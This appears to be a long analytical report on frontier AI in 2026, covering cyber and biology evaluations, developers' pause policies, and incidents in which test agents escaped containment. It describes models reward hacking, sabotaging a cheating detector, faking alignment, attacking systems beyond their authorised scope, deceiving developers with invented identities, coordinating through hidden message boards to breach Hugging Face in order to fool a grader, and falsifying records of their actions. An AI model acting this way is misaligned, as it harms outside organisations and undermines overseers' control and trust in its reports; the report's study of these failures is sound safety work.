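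The results came out in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

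Zero Energy was easier to attack than many real networks. No security team was watching it, AISI had turned off a Windows protection for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The mistake weakens any claim that the models could break in from outside, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

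AISI also disabled the safeguards meant to block such attacks in the public versions. The test is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a good one to the risks that begin with training, since a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters.

Biological ability is harder to test, because a model can do well on written questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner at the bench. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the core tasks, a difference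 that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is still good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also didn't test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, and they may be the more dangerous users.

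### Behaviour under test

A model can be capable of harm without being inclined to do it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found one way training could accidentally produce that inclination. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might make a program report that it has passed its tests when it has not. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning that they knew could be exploited this way.

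The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks with software tools, so testers who had only chatted with it would have missed the problem.

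MacDiarmid and colleagues also found remedies. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the flawed tasks. Developers at least now know of the danger and have a simple way to reduce it.

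Shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AISI placed the model in simulated security exercises and recorded what it did beyond the task. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

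Unclear instructions may explain some of this. But after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on others. It often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Clearer instructions would not have prevented other cases, reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, in which the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

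AISI drew on earlier incidents to find this kind of failure and had switched off the safeguards, so customers should not expect such attacks at the 29.2% rate. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI thought the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation, and the real breaches of 2026 make that hard to dismiss.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of results from its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done. Inaccurate reporting makes it more serious when a model exceeds its instructions, because people who rely on its account of its work may not find out. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a bad test result can stop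 a developer from releasing a product but, like Meta's delay of Muse, it restricted only the release.

Outside testers also found new vulnerabilities in the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

Behaviour tests may become less informative as models improve. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. METR's *Notes* explain that an environment often looks fake, or a task looks like a trap. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a trap may not behave well elsewhere. A model could also look worse than it is if it recognises that a target is simulated and treats attacking it as part of a game.

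### Evidence for continuing

Some laboratory results support the developers. Anthropic has built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and run safety experiments largely by themselves, and reported on this work in August 2026. In an experiment published that April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the stronger model's potential in a week, and the agents then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

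The experiment suited the agents because a computer could score every attempt. Much of alignment research has no such score, and people may disagree about what success would look like. The agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating, and when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to training one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Better agents of this kind could speed up safety research, but they could equally speed up work on making models more capable, so the net effect on risk depends on how a company divides the agents' work between the two.

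Developers can also point to their own risk assessments. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". It had raised the rating to that level in its August Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on that report, the company also raised its rating for some chemical and biological risks after discovering that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but expressed less confidence in it because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

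These ratings are judgements, and outsiders have disputed one. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. The assessments count against the charge that Anthropic simply ignores the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that the danger is small, especially since "low" is not a probability that can be compared with a risk limit for nuclear reactors.

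AISI's results also support Amodei's point that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, which is a reason to keep training them. Researchers with access only to GPT-5.5 would have seen none of the attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out, and those with only GPT-5.6 Sol would not have seen the experimental method that later models used to get through Zero Energy. A safety technique that works on a weak model might also fail on a strong one, and researchers need a strong model to find out.

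But this argument supports access to the strongest existing models, which a halt to new training would not take away. MacDiarmid and colleagues found both a problem and a remedy using 2025 models. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model freed more staff for safety and monitoring, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, and the company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Researchers would run short of useful things to learn from existing models only in a long pause. In that case, the argument favours training somewhat stronger models in small steps, with enough time to study each one, which is closer to pacing than to business as usual.

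### How much AI speeds up AI research

The faster developers produce new models, the less time researchers have to study each one. AI may be speeding up development by helping to write code, run experiments and analyse results, but its effect has proved difficult to measure even for ordinary programming. METR (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers in an early 2025 trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain may have been larger, because the trial left out many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

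Workers' own estimates are higher. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came from informal polls and interviews. METR considered such answers very weak evidence, and the developers in its 2025 trial had shown how unreliable self-estimates can be.

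The amount of code a company produces is easier to count, but it measures research only indirectly. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Based on this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output, provided each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR has found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

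Even a large gain in researchers' output would speed up progress by less than the gain itself, because experiments also need computing time. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work by staff and half on waiting for experiments to run. If the staff worked four times as fast, the project would finish 1.6 times as fast, and if they worked 12 times as fast, it would finish only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a more detailed calculation and gives a similar figure of 1.75 for a fourfold gain. The staff's claims could therefore be true even if Anthropic's models were improving at much less than 12 times the earlier rate.

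METR tried to measure the improvement itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. It found that scores on an index of many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, which METR called very uncertain.

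The data included several models that Anthropic had not released, which is partly why outsiders had not seen such a clear change. METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than the confidence interval, and is that the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found an acceleration across the industry after developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, but similarly warns that models may not have improved as much on tasks that are harder to check.

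Outsiders cannot check most of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's conclusions harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable concern for someone who wants the field to slow down, though withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models. METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

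Anthropic's own estimate was lower. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In September it still found no sustained doubling. That month's Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher partly because it reflects newer models, and 1.5 is at the edge of METR's confidence interval.

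METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's August statement compared its present pace with what it would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase that METR found, then without AI Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast as that. Both statements could then be correct. The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed that threshold.

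Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without moving much faster if the remaining work takes most of the time. The index is more useful as a warning about oversight, because people will probably understand less of the research as they lead less of it.

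Other researchers doubt that these changes amount to an explosion in AI progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models can improve greatly on standard tests without getting much better at the work needed to build their successors. Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR have asked whether AI has increased the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Counting discoveries is a tougher test than counting merged code, because a company can produce much more code without discovering anything.

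Cunningham has also worked with Parker Whitfill on whether the feedback could sustain itself. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster, but each further improvement takes 20% more research than the last. The time between improvements then shrinks by about 8% with every model, and progress keeps accelerating. If the two percentages are swapped, the time grows by about 8% and the acceleration fades. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

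Most of these findings are therefore compatible. Anthropic's models can be improving about twice as fast as before on tests with clear answers while OpenAI's models make little progress on research tasks and published discoveries lag behind both. The main disagreement is over whether faster progress on tests will soon produce AI that can do research without people, and past test scores cannot settle that. But if the pace of improvement has recently doubled at even one leading company, researchers would have half as long to study each step in capability.

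### What a test before release can say about the next training run

Test results predict danger in the next model better than they predict safety. If a model can already break into a defended network, its successor probably can too, so its developer should have strong security in place before the next training run begins. A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence that its successor will also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

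Good behaviour is no easier to extrapolate from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 made no out-of-scope attacks in testing, but the models that followed it did. AISI says testers also need to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and calls this an urgent and open problem. A new training run may use different tasks and scoring, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that flaws in either can change a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks.

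Testers can still tell a developer whether its current model is trustworthy enough to help with the next training run, which is useful when models write so much of the training code. A developer can also test a new model at intervals during training and stop if the results are bad. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that waiting to test until just before release would be too late. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with both the pace of development and the cost of computing. If a developer trains models faster than evaluators can test them, it will begin its next run before anyone has properly understood the last model.

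## Incidents during training and testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, during a test of how well they could hack. Nobody had told the models to attack the company. Other incidents came to light the same summer, and together they are the most direct evidence that a frontier model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

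### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent (a copy of a model working with software tools) a program that contains a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to break in and retrieve hidden data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

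Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate by leaving notes in a shared service that supplied them with software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

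After reaching the internet, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud services and internal messaging. They went from a single server to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

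The agents did little damage with this access. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security expert Schneier writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to be related to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network started an investigation that led back to Hugging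 Face, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July.

The attack might have gone further. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators they identified, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, before Hugging Face shut them out. The researchers could not find out why the agents stopped.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents misusing the shared service during an earlier ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then crashed the service. On 5 July, investigators found that agents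 had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance. This matters for the charge of recklessness, which requires conscious disregard. Several teams each knew part of what was happening, and a company that fails to put such warnings together looks more negligent than reckless. The staff on call on 27 June come closest to recklessness because they knew what the agents were doing and let the run continue, though nothing suggests they foresaw an attack on another company. If a similar incident happened again, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it did not know the risk.

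Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. However, Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though a person can be reckless without malice.

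### What drove the agents

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and while looking they came across messages from other stuck agents.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

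The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have been manipulative. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. No agent tried to alert a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it.

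At least a fifth of the agents also showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. They were nearly always trying to deceive the automated grader, not OpenAI's staff. This makes the behaviour look more like cheating in an exam than plotting against the company, but a technique that deceives a grader could also deceive a person who relied on the same record.

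OpenAI traces some of this to how it trained the research model. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The explanation is plausible, because MacDiarmid and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour.

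However, outsiders have not confirmed it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

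### Other incidents of 2026

At least one similar breach preceded the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, first in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September incident listed in the table below. The table gives the time from each incident to its disclosure, counted from the earliest event if there were several.

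| Date | Developer and stage | What the agents reached or did, and any damage | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic, evaluation | Breached three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Three to four months |
| 26 May | OpenAI, training | Used exposed credentials to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face | Up to three months |
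| 26 June to 19 July | OpenAI, evaluation | Took administrator control of an internal service, which crashed, and later of a research cluster, which OpenAI had to rebuild | Up to two months |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI, evaluation | Took credentials, private code and some private data from Hugging Face | Five days by Hugging Face, ten by OpenAI |
| By August | Anthropic and OpenAI models, evaluation by the UK's AISI | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in tests with live internet access, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project | AISI published its own report |
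| 20 September | OpenAI, training | Got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot | About five days |

Another incident, in June, involved a Medicare portal. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Models from Meta and Google were involved in incidents during tests by the security company Irregular, so the problem extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

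### A warning or a configuration error?

Amodei sees the Hugging Face attack as a preview of something much worse. His forecast of a catastrophic attack within six to twelve months assumes that models will become much better at hacking, keep the same tendencies, and be able to get past whatever defences developers build in the meantime.

GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range is good evidence for the first. The second is less certain. Astra went out of scope more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulations. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, but nobody yet knows how well this works.

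Others think the incidents resulted from mistakes in setting up tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. On this view, OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, connected them through a shared service and failed to monitor their reasoning. A company can correct these errors, and the agents did little damage despite them.

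OpenAI's later experiments partly support this view. When it ran its models with the instructions and surrounding software used for ordinary ChatGPT users, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may work less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

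Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but it is hard to guarantee. OpenAI repaired its test environment after the July outage, and agents got out again within a day by exploiting previously unknown flaws. It then spent the summer on a much more thorough overhaul, but in September an agent in training still got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, so its ability to catch such behaviour may have improved more than its ability to contain it. Isolation also cannot contain agents that customers deliberately connect to the internet.

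The small amount of damage is only partly reassuring. The agents had enough access to do much more damage, but they were looking for information about a grader. One noted that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and held back because of the ethical risks, but it kept using its other stolen credentials. Its restraint is some evidence that training had given the model useful inhibitions, but Hugging Face should not have had to depend on them.

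OpenAI accepts much of both accounts. It blames missing safeguards for the attack, but also calls it a "warning shot" and says that models this capable could escape human control. The two accounts are compatible as explanations of what happened in July, but they differ over whether defences can keep up with models that discover new flaws on their own. The incidents of one summer are not enough to settle that question.

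### What the incidents leave out

No one has published a count of the training runs and tests that went smoothly, so the share that led to incidents can't be calculated. In the Hugging Face case, the rate of participation also depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% joined the attack. Among agents that had spent several hours on the message board, more than 90% joined. The lower figure could make the models seem safer than they are, because most agents never found the message board and so never had to choose whether to join.

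The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. An incident with no outside victim can easily remain secret or go unnoticed, as the message boards did for weeks. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and included breaches that were months old. Records that no one has searched may well contain others. But journalists seldom report tests in which nothing goes wrong, so a reader of the news would probably overestimate the share of tests that end badly.

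Outside investigators face a related difficulty, because they depend on companies for access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's admission that it missed warnings is easier to trust than its account of how well its new safeguards work, because the admission does not benefit the company.

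### Would a limit on training have helped?

A halt to reinforcement learning would have prevented the incidents of May and September, because they happened during training. Most of the others happened while developers or AISI were testing existing models. A halt on 1 July would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A halt from the beginning of May would probably have prevented the attack, because OpenAI trained the research model in May and June. But a ban on training anything larger than existing models might not have covered the research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would not have covered the reinforcement learning during which the cheating increased. The research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one of its agents reproduced a method for running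 commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Licensing could also have helped if the regulator had required developers to monitor models' behaviour during training and stop training when that behaviour got worse. OpenAI found the rise in cheating only when it reviewed the records after the attack. If it had looked earlier, it could have corrected the scoring or kept the model out of a hacking test. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, and it paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

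Once the models existed, secure test environments would have done more to prevent the Hugging Face attack than any limit on training. Mandatory testing would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was already testing the models, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities without setting standards for containing the models could lead to more such incidents.

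## The developers' record of pausing

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, before it had any policy on pausing, but kept testing the model instead of releasing it because Amodei was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the wait probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

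### From a promise to stop to a promise to report

In September 2023 Anthropic replaced this kind of case-by-case judgement with a written rule, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the security and safeguards that a model with certain dangerous abilities would need. Anthropic would test its models during and after training. If a model developed those abilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the training of stronger models until they were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own safety frameworks.

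Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its reason was that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Clark also co-wrote a 2026 report stating that Anthropic would pause only if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out.

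Tegmark thinks the companies created the problem they now complain about. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* relays his remark to Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That criticism is fair to the industry as a whole but less fair to Anthropic, which supported California's SB 53, a law requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks. However, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic responded to the law by becoming the first developer to write a second, weaker framework for legal purposes, with nothing binding on internal deployment. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his list of grievances.

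OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so only the Critical level restricts training. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so. Both companies' frameworks now make allowance for what competitors do.

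On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later because it judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic reached a threshold of its own on 10 November. It said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner explains that the policy allows this because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores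 will act late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until it had already happened.

An outside review suggests that Anthropic may have been late this time as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards a later date for the crossing, so it is far from proven that the announcement was late.

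Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and do more security research and alignment testing. All of this is worth doing, but a developer can do it while training at full speed. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to delay further training until the safeguards were in place.

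### Six restraints in six months

The table lists the main pauses, delays and cancelled releases of 2026. The last column shows how an outsider could verify that the company did what it said.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | RL training of its latest models for deployment | Some other work under stricter controls | Two weeks | OpenAI's own account |
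| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same attack | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs, once the two weeks were over | Longer than the first halt | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' unauthorised actions in tests | Outside cyber evaluations, riskier RL tasks, new product features | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions during training | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Anything outside that description, such as work on weaker models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI's own account |
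| OpenAI, 28 September | Poor results in its own safety tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra | Permanent for that version | The model's absence from the market |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a stricter standard for its next model | Pretraining of that model; general release of new frontier models | Research with existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining | METR's staff inside the company could probably check |

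The two summer halts led to some changes at both companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI installed monitoring meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and calls a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 of its product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could go back to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A pause with exit criteria is better than one that ends on a fixed date because staff cannot wait it out, although Anthropic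 wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them.

Axios also observes that neither company was stopping, and METR's study of Anthropic supports this. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models that had finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The summer pause may have slowed these runs or made them safer, but Anthropic kept producing a new model roughly every month or two.

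OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not hold up the series for long either. AISI was reporting on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

### Anthropic's November measures

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is the most interesting of the six because no accident forced it. Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Delaying pretraining, unlike delaying release, addresses the danger that the weights will be stolen. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

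Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. The second measure came late in the autumn. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and the system card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November.

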